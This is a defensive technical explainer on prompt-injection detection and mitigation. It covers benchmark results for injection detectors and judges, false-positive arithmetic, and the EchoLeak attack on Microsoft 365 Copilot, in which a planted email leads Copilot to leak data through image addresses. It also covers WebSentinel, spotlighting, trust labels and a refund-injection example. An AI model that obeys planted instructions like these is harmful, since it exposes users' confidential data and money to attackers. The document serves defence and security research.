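When Rebuff used GPT-3.5 as its judge, the model flagged half of the harmless prompts, and some attacks made it follow the prompt's instructions instead of scoring the prompt. GPT-4o resisted those attacks, but the researchers found that a specially written prompt could still get it to return a harmless score. This was possible because Rebuff's template inserted the untrusted prompt among the judge's own instructions, a flaw similar to the one that allows SQL injection when a program inserts user input into a database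 query. The researchers reported the weakness to Rebuff's developers.

Vigil and Rebuff also check the model's answer for a canary word, a random string they place in the system instructions. If the string appears in an answer, the instructions have leaked. Vigil's canary caught none of the attacks and Rebuff's caught almost none, because the model revealed its instructions without the string. After the researchers added a sentence telling the model what the string was for, Rebuff's canary caught 41% to 94% of attacks, depending on the class.

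The complete systems performed differently because they combine their detectors differently. Rebuff raises an alarm if any detector does. With the researchers' improvements, it caught 98.1% of attacks and flagged 3.4% of harmless prompts. Vigil raises an alarm if a pattern rule or the canary matches, or if its classifier and similarity detector both flag the prompt. It caught 83.8% of attacks and flagged no harmless prompts.

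Vigil raised no false alarms in 1,000 prompts, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. This estimate comes from a standard statistical rule of thumb that if an event never occurs in n trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3 / n. At 0.3%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would have 3,000 false alarms a day.

The detection rates are probably inflated too. Gakh and Bahsi chose several thresholds on the same data they used to measure performance, and all their attacks had the same goal. The attacks were also dated. Only about 2% worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so most of the attacks the detectors caught would have failed against those models anyway.

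### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

In October 2024, Li and Liu examined false positives, where a detector flags a harmless prompt as an attack. Their detector results are now out of date, but the problem is not specific to any one model. For example, a classifier may flag a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning, because the word "ignore" is so common in attacks that the classifier has learned to treat it as one.

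To measure this, they compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts, selected 113 words typical of attacks, and had a language model write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. After a manual check, they had 339 prompts. They also tested each detector on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks from public collections.

| Detector in 2024 | Harmless prompts with suspicious words flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
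|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial product | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard, the researchers' own classifier | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The first column shows results from a stress test and does not estimate performance on a live service. The second column is closer to such an estimate, and even at its lowest rate, a detector would block almost one harmless prompt in 20. Cloudflare uses Llama Guard 3 to find unsafe topics, not injections, so the model's low detection rate here is not a reason to doubt that choice.

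To build InjecGuard, Li and Liu gave a trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any flag meant the classifier had learned to react to that token regardless of context. They then generated 1,000 harmless prompts containing the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The retrained classifier flagged 13% of harmless prompts that look suspicious, down from 36%, and detected attacks slightly better.

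### Language models as judges in Singapore

Le and colleagues work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which uses a judge to protect public service chatbots. They tested detectors on 929 prompts. Of these, 770 were harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic, including some forceful but legitimate orders, such as to reformat a table. The other 159 were attacks that an automated tool had written and refined. Many hid a harmful request inside a story, a research question or a piece of code, so the test covers jailbreaks at least as much as prompt injection.

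The judge first sets aside any fictional or academic framing to find the actual request, then assigns the request to a category, such as an ordinary workflow instruction or a request for detailed methods of causing harm. It reaches a provisional verdict and must write an argument against it before giving a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. The software converts this result to a score between 0 and 1, and scores above 0.5 count as attacks.

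The paper reports precision, the share of alarms that are real, instead of the false-positive rate. The counts below follow from its figures:

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 159 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 770 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 25 | 37 | 4.8% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 63 | 133 | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, an open safety model from OpenAI | 117 | 15 | 1.9% |
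| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 138 | 30 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview as judge | 146 | 37 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 125 | 3 | 0.4% |

The judges clearly beat the small classifiers here, but the comparison favours GovTech's own design because its instructions to the judge describe the kinds of harmless orders in the test set. The test set also has only 159 attacks, so the margin of error on GPT-5.1's 79% detection rate is about six percentage points either way. GovTech runs Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in production because it answers in 1.5 seconds, while GPT-5.1 takes four.

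More computation did not reliably help. Letting the models reason internally before they answered lowered their overall scores. Le and colleagues also combined judges by giving each judge i a weight wᵢ and adding up the weighted scores:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The best pair of judges scored 0.896 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the true-positive rate, against 0.880 for the best single judge. The best trio reached 0.901, and no group of four did better. Several pairs scored lower than the better of their two judges did alone. The researchers tried 25 combinations, so some of the small gains are probably luck.

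The paper also tested a commercial product, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. The published figures imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but only 59 of the 159 attacks. A set-up error or swapped labels is a more likely cause than poor design. If the labels were swapped, Bedrock caught 100 attacks and raised three false alarms, which is close to GPT-5.1's result. The paper concludes that its judges outperform Bedrock, but buyers shouldn't rely on this comparison until somebody repeats it.

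### Detection at very low false-positive rates

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that a detector is practical only if it almost never flags harmless prompts. They therefore measured how many attacks each detector caught at fixed false-positive rates, from 1% down to 0.05%.

The PromptShield paper uses a test set of about 24,000 prompts. Some are ordinary conversations with a chatbot, which the paper counts as harmless because users have little reason to attack themselves. The rest are text that an application assembles from its own instructions and outside data, with an injection hidden in some of the data. The paper's own classifier, also called PromptShield, was trained on 20,000 other prompts with different attack phrases, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising them.

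| Detector | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 2.0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8% | 65.3% |

The larger PromptShield performed far better, but it is a full language model and needs much more computation than the small classifiers. It also did worse with less training data, catching only 28.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when trained on 1,000 prompts instead of 20,000.

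The area under the curve, a popular summary statistic, hides these differences because it averages a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Prompt Guard scored higher than InjecGuard on this measure, 0.874 to 0.765, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Jacob and colleagues admit that they set the thresholds on the test data and should have used separate data, as a real operator would have to. The lowest false-positive rates are also based on few errors. If about half the test prompts were harmless, a rate of 0.1% amounts to only 12 false alarms. The test excludes computer-optimised attacks, multi-turn conversations and tool calls. A detector that treats all chatbot conversation as harmless is suited to catching injections in outside data, not users' direct attacks on a company's assistant.

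### The same classifier in four tests

Protect AI's classifier appears in all four evaluations, which makes it possible to judge the tests as well as the detector:

| Test | Attacks | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gakh and Bahsi | Requests for the system instructions | 96.8% | 1.4% |
| Li and Liu | Attacks from two public collections | 48.6% | 13.8% |
| Le and colleagues | Disguised harmful requests | 39.6% | 17.3% |
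| Jacob and colleagues | Injections in outside data | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The first and last rows show opposite results at similar false-positive rates, though their thresholds differ. The classifier had probably learned from attacks much like those in the first test. Jacob and colleagues checked, as well as they could, that the data in the last test did not overlap with the classifier's training data.

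Which labels a test counts can matter just as much. Li and Liu found that Prompt Guard flagged 73% of ordinary harmless prompts, whereas Jacob and colleagues measured 2.9% at its default threshold. Prompt Guard has separate labels for jailbreaks and injections, and its injection label applies even to a simple greeting. Jacob and colleagues counted only the jailbreak label after asking the developers, while Li and Liu probably counted both.

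A single published detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will perform on another service. Operators who run their own tests should choose attacks relevant to what their application does.

### A million prompts and a hundred attacks

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of which are attacks, and its operator runs the larger PromptShield detector at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the detector caught 65.3% of attacks in the test.

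- The detector catches 100 × 0.653, or about 65 attacks, and misses 35.
- It flags 999,900 × 0.001, or about 1,000 harmless prompts.
- Of roughly 1,065 alarms, 65 are real, which is 6.1%.

In general, if t is the true-positive rate, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate (the share of all prompts that are attacks), the share of alarms that are real is

precision = t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

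The same calculation for the other thresholds in the test gives:

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

Spending one minute on each alarm would take almost 18 hours of work a day at the 0.1% setting and 168 hours at 1%. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the detector could flag only about one in 15,000 harmless prompts. Operators who choose between Cloudflare's suggested thresholds also trade detection against false alarms, but without knowing the rate of either.

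Test sets with many attacks understate the share of alarms that would be false on a service where attacks are rare. In GovTech's test, where 17% of prompts were attacks, 98% of GPT-5.1's alarms were real. At the same error rates, GPT-5.1 would raise about 79 real alarms and 3,900 false ones on the million-prompt service, so only 2% of its alarms would be real.

The rate of a hundred attacks per million prompts is an assumption, and the true rate may be lower for content that an assistant retrieves. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000. At that rate, fewer than 1% of PromptShield's alarms at the 0.1% setting would be real attacks.

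Operators can raise the share of alarms that are real by using a fast classifier to select prompts for a slower judge. PromptShield, set to a 1% false-positive rate, would send the judge 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless prompts. If GPT-5.1 were the judge and made errors at the same rates as in GovTech's test, it would confirm about 75 of the attacks and flag 39 harmless prompts. About two thirds of the final alarms would be real, and 99% of users would never wait for the judge.

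That estimate is optimistic, because harmless prompts that fool a classifier tend to look like attacks and may fool the judge as well. If the judge flagged 10% of them, there would again be about 1,000 false alarms a day. The design is still worth testing, but an operator should measure the judge on prompts the first detector has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

### Why prompts have no parameterised query

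Prompt injection will probably never have a fix like the parameterised query, which permanently stops SQL injection, argues David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC published his post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

His argument starts with databases, which carry out instructions but store or compare data. A parameterised query enforces that difference.

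A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The developer intends the scoring prompt as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens with no enforced boundary. Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but it can still succeed.

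Gakh and Bahsi call prompt injection conceptually the same as older injection attacks, but they agree that separating code from data is not enough to prevent it, because both are in ordinary human language. They and David C disagree mostly about the name. David C thinks it matters because it leads web developers to expect a complete fix.

He prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater privileges on the attacker's behalf. On this view, the important question is what the model can do once someone has misled it. He recommends ordinary, non-AI controls on the actions a system can take. For example, a model processing a stranger's email should have no more access to tools than the stranger would. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language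 model.

This argument is based on how current models work and is not a mathematical proof, and David C says only that prompt injection "may never be" fully solved. But it explains why better detectors alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The RASP agent in the shop could check whether a customer's input had become part of the command, whereas a prompt detector can only estimate what the text will make a model do.

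### How many attacks there are to recognise

Damianakis and Psounis show why a list of known attacks can't be complete. If a model's vocabulary has V tokens, the number of possible texts with k tokens is

N = Vᵏ

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. Merging 20 public collections and removing duplicates left 444,498 distinct attack instructions.

The larger number overstates the problem, since almost all of those texts are gibberish. The survey's classification suggests that working attacks have much more structure. It sorts them into six classes by how they influence the model, such as imitating a trusted source, giving the model a reason to comply or placing the request in an invented situation. Most attacks combine several techniques from only a few classes. A detector that learned these techniques could in principle recognise many new wordings.

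Current tests may not show whether a detector has learned to recognise the different classes of attack. Damianakis and Psounis found that widely used benchmarks for AI agents cover only some of these classes. Entrants in a public competition, who could adapt to the defences, favoured methods that those benchmarks underrepresent. A detector can therefore do well on a benchmark and still be weak against the attacks people actually choose.

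*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers defeated 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Some newer detectors reportedly do better. *PIShield* (2025), released the same month, describes a detector that examines a language model's internal representations, the numbers the model calculates while processing text. Its developers report that it withstood strong adaptive attacks, but admit that it may flag harmless instructions in a document, such as the steps in a manual. They ran these tests themselves, and the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also looked strong in their own developers' tests. A year later, Damianakis and Psounis wrote that the field still broadly viewed prompt injection as a problem that can be contained but not solved.

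### What an imperfect filter can still do

Detectors may still be worth using because attackers rarely succeed at once. In the competitions that Damianakis and Psounis studied, about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded. David C argues that attackers of real systems will probably also have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls and other odd behaviour can expose them early. He recommends logging enough to notice this, possibly including the model's full input and output. He warns against filters that only block known bad phrases, and against any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

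Repeated attempts help even a mediocre detector. If it catches each attempt with probability t, and the attempts are independent, the chance that m attempts raise no alarm is

P = (1 − t)ᵐ

If a detector catches 65.3% of attack prompts, an attacker has a 35% chance of avoiding an alarm on one attempt and a 4% chance of avoiding one across three independent attempts. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker can practise elsewhere, such as on a private copy of an open-source detector, and then send only a prompt known to pass.

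Operators can also make the alarms more useful by counting them per account. Suppose the million prompts come from 50,000 users who send 20 each. If errors were independent and the false-positive rate was 0.1%, three false alarms in one day on the same harmless user's account would occur only about once every 17 days across the whole service. An account with three alarms would therefore deserve immediate attention. In practice the errors are not independent, because a novelist or a security teacher may write suspicious-looking prompts all day. Reviewers can learn to recognise those accounts, though.

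Alarms of this kind can trigger milder responses than a block. The application could switch off tool calls for the rest of the session, or ask the user to confirm an email before sending it. A false alarm then delays a harmless user by a few seconds, so a lower threshold is acceptable.

For indirect injections, the application can count alarms by the sender or website that supplied the text, if it records where each passage in the prompt came from. Counting alarms by account doesn't work for these attacks because the account belongs to the victim and the attacker may need only one message.

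## Instructions hidden in a retrieved email: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an indirect prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee a single email containing instructions for the model. Copilot might follow those instructions later while answering an innocent question from the employee, and its answer could then send confidential data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw before disclosing it on 11 June 2025.

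### From the inbox to the answer

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and it can read whatever the employee can. An outsider can't query Copilot or open those files, but can add text to the mailbox by sending an email.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public information:

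1. The attacker sends an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for the model.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something at work, such as the state of a project.
3. Copilot's search returns the attacker's email together with internal documents, and all of them go into the same prompt.
4. The model follows the email's instructions and writes confidential details from the prompt into the web address of an image in its answer.
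5. The employee's browser or mail program loads the image automatically. The request carries the address, including the confidential details, out to the attacker's server.

Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But it works only if the employee uses Copilot and Copilot's search selects the attacker's email, so the attacker can't be sure whether or when the theft will happen.

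An earlier Copilot flaw did require the user to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a phishing email that made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in that link. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

### Severity and known exploitation

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that his team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed it after its engineers found further flaws in May. The process took nearly five months, which Gruss considered very long.

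Customers had nothing to install, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Unlike the operator of a Langflow server, they also couldn't have applied a virtual patch, because they didn't know about the flaw and Microsoft's servers assembled the prompt.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while NVD gave it 7.5. According to the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), both treated it as an attack over the network that needs no account and no action by the victim, and both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. The scores differ because Microsoft also judged that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some information, and NVD did not.

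Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real customer. ExploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists the flaw as not exploited, and so does CISA's assessment from three days after the disclosure. However, a customer would have had trouble finding a past attack, because Copilot's answer hid the email's influence and the data left through a Microsoft service. The evidence against past attacks therefore presumably depends on what Microsoft could find in its own records.

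### What each defence would have received

The table below shows how the attack would get past the defences described so far if a service like Copilot had all of them. Microsoft has not stated that Copilot does.

| Defence | What reaches it | Why it finds nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and malware filter | The attacker's email | The email has no malicious attachment or phishing link |
| WAF in front of the chat interface | The employee's question | The question is harmless and comes from a legitimate user |
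| RASP agent with hooks for files, programs and databases | A search, a call to the model and an answer | The application performs these operations for every question |
| Kernel-level monitor | Connections between the service's own machines | The connections are normal |
| The customer's network monitoring | A request from the browser to a Microsoft service | The outside address is inside an encrypted request |

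The malicious text arrives by email, and Copilot adds it to the prompt inside the service, so neither the WAF nor a prompt detector at the edge receives it.

A RASP agent could also hook the function that returns search results. It would then receive the email's text and sender before the model did, but it would still need a way to decide how to handle them.

### Three filters that did not suffice

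Microsoft had three defences on this path. A classifier checked incoming content for indirect injections, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. A content security policy listed the addresses from which the browser could load images and other material for a page.

EchoLeak got past all three defences. The classifier didn't flag the email, and the link filter didn't recognise every kind of link. The browser enforced the content security policy correctly, but its list of approved addresses included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

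In an account published the following month, Microsoft (2025) divided its defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, while a deterministic one guarantees that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. By this definition, the classifier is probabilistic, and the link filter and the content security policy are deterministic.

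The guarantee covers only the cases that the rule's author thought of. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks and two fixed filters each stop 90% of the known ways to send data out. Once an attacker finds a way past both filters, it works every time. Only the classifier can then stop the attack, so 10% of attempts succeed, rather than the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three miss rates.

| Control | Where it acts | Kind |
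|---|---|---|
| Prompt detector on retrieved text | Before the text enters the prompt | Statistical |
| Marking outside text in the prompt | Prompt assembly | Statistical |
| Excluding outside email from searches | Retrieval | Deterministic |
| Access permissions and confidentiality labels | Retrieval | Deterministic |
| Removing links and images | Before the answer reaches the user | Deterministic |
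| Content security policy | The user's browser | Deterministic |

### Scanning email before the model reads it

Microsoft sells its classifier for injections as Prompt Shields. An application can send it each retrieved passage and leave out the ones it flags.

Scanning at retrieval means checking many passages for each question, so false alarms add up. With 20 harmless passages and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per passage, about one question in 50 would raise a false alarm. If every alarm blocked the answer, those questions would needlessly go unanswered. Dropping only the flagged passage is much less disruptive because Copilot can still answer from the other 19, though it should tell the employee that it left something out.

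An operator could also scan each email on arrival. Nobody is waiting for an answer then, so there is time for a slower and more accurate detector, such as a language model used as a judge. But the operator would pay to scan many emails that no search will ever return, and old results wouldn't benefit from later improvements to the detector. It might be sensible to scan on arrival and check again at retrieval with a fast classifier.

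### WebSentinel: checking a passage against its surroundings

Most of the detectors tested earlier judge a text by itself. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also uses the surrounding page. The detector is for web agents, AI systems that operate websites by clicking and typing for a user.

WebSentinel first picks out the parts of a page where an attacker might have inserted content. It looks for eight kinds of segment, including forms, pop-ups, comments, emails and chat messages. It finds most of them by matching patterns in the page's code, but pop-ups vary too much for that, so it uses a language model to find those.

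A second language model then examines each segment together with a shortened copy of the page. It works out what the page is for and checks whether the segment duplicates something already there, pressures or misleads the reader, or asks for sensitive data. To guard against false alarms, it also checks whether the segment is a normal part of such a page, like a card number field at a checkout. If the model judges any segment contaminated, WebSentinel flags the page and reports which segment was responsible.

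The researchers tested WebSentinel on 3,698 contaminated pages from five published attacks and 1,252 clean pages, with GPT-4o in both roles. It missed 0% to 1.2% of the contaminated pages, depending on the attack, and flagged 0.3% to 1.4% of the clean ones, depending on the category. Its overall accuracy was 99.1%, compared with 87.1% for PromptArmor, the best existing detector, using the same model.

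The researchers also removed parts of the design one at a time. They measured missed attacks on pages with an added form or duplicated element, and false alarms on 76 clean pages:

| Version | Contaminated pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Without the series of questions | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Without the rest of the page | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Without picking out segments | 62.3% | 39.5% |

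A form asking for an address looks much the same on a legitimate page and a contaminated one, so the second model can recognise the injected form only if it also has the original. Shortening the pages had little effect on accuracy, but the full pages had 11 times as many tokens as the shortened ones and took six times as long.

WebSentinel would probably do worse outside this test. Its eight kinds of segment correspond to the five attacks in the test, so it would never examine an injection placed in some other part of a page. Several of its code patterns are also specific to sites such as Reddit and GitLab.

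Wang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, a program that rewrote its injections up to 20 times to get past the detector. The miss rate rose only from 0.7% to 2%. Attacks succeeded 64% of the time without WebSentinel and 6% with it, because text mild enough to pass the checks was often too mild to mislead the agent. But the test used a single set of 144 pages, and 20 attempts is few for a determined attacker. The researchers list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

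### How far the results apply to email

Email made up a small part of the test. The published averages imply about 20 contaminated emails and 66 clean ones, all displayed inside web pages. WebSentinel missed only one page in the set that included the contaminated emails, so it caught nearly all of them, and it flagged none of the clean ones. With so few clean emails, though, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3 / 66, or about 4.5%. A company that receives 100,000 emails a day might therefore get between zero and 4,500 false alarms a day.

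A mailbox also offers less context than a web page. A pop-up with orders for an AI agent is out of place on a news page, which has one evident purpose. An inbox has no single purpose, and business email routinely contains orders, deadlines, links and requests for figures. WebSentinel's questions about pressure and sensitive data would probably flag many honest but urgent messages from managers. To limit false alarms, it also treats text without coercive or misleading instructions as usually harmless, so it might have let through EchoLeak's email, which resembled ordinary correspondence.

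An email detector could still adapt the method by comparing a message with earlier correspondence from the same sender, or with the question the employee has just asked. Developers could test such a detector on the 370,000 prompts that Microsoft released from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked defences against prompt injection. These prompts match email more closely than a collection of web pages does.

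### Marking where text came from

An application can identify which passages came from outside the company, even if it can't detect which are hostile. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks these passages for the model in one of three ways. The application can put random markers before and after the outside text, insert a special character between all its words, or convert the whole text to an encoding such as base64. The developer instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

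Spotlighting offers only statistical protection, because the model may still obey the marked text. A deterministic defense has to act outside the model. Reddy and Gujral suggest dividing sources by level of trust, so that the assistant answers from internal sources by default and uses outside email only when the employee asks for it.

Another approach, information-flow control, lets the model read outside text but limits what the application may do with the result. Microsoft has developed an experimental system of this kind, called FIDES. In a simple version, each passage gets a trust label t of 1 if it is internal and 0 if it came from outside, and the answer inherits the lowest label in the prompt:

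t(answer) = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

If nine passages are internal and one is an outside email, the answer is labeled 0, and the application shows it as plain text without links or images. No wording in the email can change this, because ordinary code computes the label.

The drawback is that many answers would lose their links. If 10% of passages come from outside and a search returns 20 at random, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of answers would contain no outside text. The company assistant described earlier, whose job includes handling customers' emails, would hardly ever give an unrestricted answer. The restriction should therefore be one that employees can tolerate, such as removing images rather than withholding the whole answer.

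Existing permissions can also limit what an attacker steals. A Microsoft customer can label files as confidential and prevent Copilot from summarising them, so an attacker can't use an injection to steal their contents, because Copilot never retrieves them. This protects only the files that someone has labelled.

### Restricting links and images in the answer

EchoLeak's last step needed an image address that the model could write freely. A 200-character address, with 64 possible values for each character, can carry 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, which is enough for a password or the main figure in a contract. If the application let the model choose only from 1,000 fixed images, each choice could reveal at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, and only to someone who could see which image the browser loaded.

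The simplest rule is to display no images or links that the model has written. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon did this with links in its Amazon Q for Business assistant after a similar flaw. A company that wants to keep some links can replace the model's addresses with references to documents that the search returned, and have the application fill in the addresses. This is safer than searching the answer for bad links, because it doesn't rely on a filter to recognise every way of writing one.

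A content security policy is a useful second barrier that a WAF's operator can add. It is an HTTP response header, so a reverse proxy can attach it without any change to the application. All approved addresses need checking, because approving a service that fetches other addresses on request in effect approves every address it can fetch. Reddy and Gujral recommend sending images through a proxy that accepts only addresses the application has signed, with an expiry time.

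Their paper rates eight kinds of defence against each step of EchoLeak. For the last step, the theft itself, it favours address lists, strict content security policies, signed proxies and human approval. These ratings are reasoned guesses. One passage refers to "our tests", but the limitations section states that the researchers ran no experiments.

Microsoft has since fixed the same kind of gap more than once. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes CVE-2026-42824, in which Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched an image address containing stolen data, bypassing the content security policy. The attack began when the victim clicked a link containing the attacker's instructions for Copilot. A WAF would at least have received those instructions, since they were part of the requested address.

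In December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks that begin with an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's injection filters again failed to stop them. Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato complained of "too little progress" since EchoLeak. It has an interest in saying this because it sells security products, but one of the three attacks again used Bing to fetch an image address.

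The other two didn't need the browser. In one, Copilot created a document containing an outside address, and Microsoft's servers contacted that address while processing the file. A content security policy has no effect on such requests, because only browsers enforce it. ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in OpenAI's Deep Research tool, also bypassed the browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the tool contacted the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or on their company's computers. The servers that fetch pages and process files therefore need their own lists of permitted destinations.

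The remaining attack used the sandbox in which Copilot runs Python code. Microsoft had intended to cut the sandbox off from outside networks, but the researchers found ways to send data out directly. An operator who gives an assistant a similar sandbox should block its outgoing connections at the network level, outside the sandbox, so that code running inside can't change the rule.

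## Inspecting an agent from inside its own process: Cisco's runtime SDK

A company that builds its own AI agent can put a hook inside it, which Microsoft's customers could not do with Copilot. Cisco sells an inspection service for such agents. Developers add Cisco's Python software development kit (SDK) to their program and call `agentsec.protect()`. According to Cisco, running this function once sends every model call, and every tool call over the Model Context Protocol, through the service without any other change to the application's code.

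The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets language-model applications call tools, read data and fetch prompt templates on outside servers. An agent might use it to search a company's orders or issue a refund.

Cisco's SDK uses the same method as RASP, but its hooks are in the libraries that send prompts to models and requests to tools, whereas the shop's hook was in the database driver.

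### One call through the SDK

A running Python program can replace a function in a library it has loaded, a technique called monkey-patching. `protect()` uses monkey-patching to wrap the methods that call models and tools. Cisco tells developers to import their model library only after calling `protect()`, presumably because code that loaded the original method earlier could keep using the unwrapped version.

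In the SDK's API mode, a call to an OpenAI model goes as follows:

1. The agent calls `chat.completions.create()` as usual, and Cisco's wrapper runs first.
2. The wrapper sends the messages to Cisco's service, which checks them for prompt injection, sensitive data and breaches of the customer's policy.
3. The service returns a verdict with reasons.
4. If the messages pass, the wrapper calls the original method, which contacts OpenAI.
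5. The wrapper sends the model's response to the service for a second check before the agent receives it.

The SDK checks tool calls in the same way, inspecting the arguments before the call and the result afterwards. In monitor mode, it only logs violations. In enforce mode, it raises a `SecurityPolicyError`, which the developer's code has to catch so that the agent can respond sensibly. The SDK also has a gateway mode that sends all traffic through Cisco's own proxy, which does the blocking.

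The hooks receive retrieved text and tool calls that a WAF doesn't, but the verdict on a prompt is still an estimate.

### A ticket that asks for a refund

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers support tickets and can read tickets and issue refunds through MCP. A customer who paid $60 for a kettle files a complaint that includes a fake internal note saying the billing team has approved a $480 refund to a different account. The model treats the note as genuine. This is an indirect injection, like the email in EchoLeak.

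| Hook | What passes through it | What a check could find |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent reads the ticket | The ticket's number | Nothing |
| After the agent reads the ticket | The complaint and the false note | The injection, if the detector recognises it |
| Before the next model call | The developer's instructions, the task and the ticket | The same injection, among more text |
| After that model call | A proposal to refund $480 to the new account | A mismatch with the task, if the detector considers both |
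| Before the refund | The tool's name, order, amount and recipient | A breach of a fixed rule, if there is one |
| After the refund | A confirmation | Nothing that can stop the payment |

A prompt detector could easily miss the note because it contains no command to ignore earlier instructions and resembles what real billing staff write. The refund call's arguments look even more ordinary, since they are only an order number, an amount and an account.

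A fixed rule doesn't need to interpret the ticket. It can allow a refund of amount a only if

a > 0, a + r ≤ p and a ≤ L

where p is the price the customer paid, r is the amount the shop has already refunded for that order, and L is the largest refund the agent may issue without a person's approval. The rule should also require that the order belongs to the customer who filed the ticket and that the money goes back to the card that paid. With L at $100, the rule gives these results for the $60 kettle:

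| Proposed refund | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $480 to a new account | Block | Amount and recipient are both wrong |
| $60 to a new account | Block | The recipient is not the original card |
| $60 for another customer's order | Block | The order belongs to someone else |
| $60 to the original card | Allow | All conditions hold |

The ticket's text can't change the first three results as long as the price, earlier refunds and customer's identity come from the shop's own records and login system. If the model supplies the customer's identity as an argument, the ticket can influence that identity. The shop should also check and record each refund in a single database transaction. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both read r as zero, and the shop would pay the refund twice.

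A better design removes the recipient parameter from the refund tool and sends every refund to the original card, so the model cannot name another account. This is about as close as an agent can get to a parameterised query.

The rule can't check whether the fourth refund is deserved, so a customer whose kettle works perfectly may still get the $60 back by writing a persuasive ticket. Customers can gain at most the price of their own orders, and a monthly limit per customer would reduce that further.

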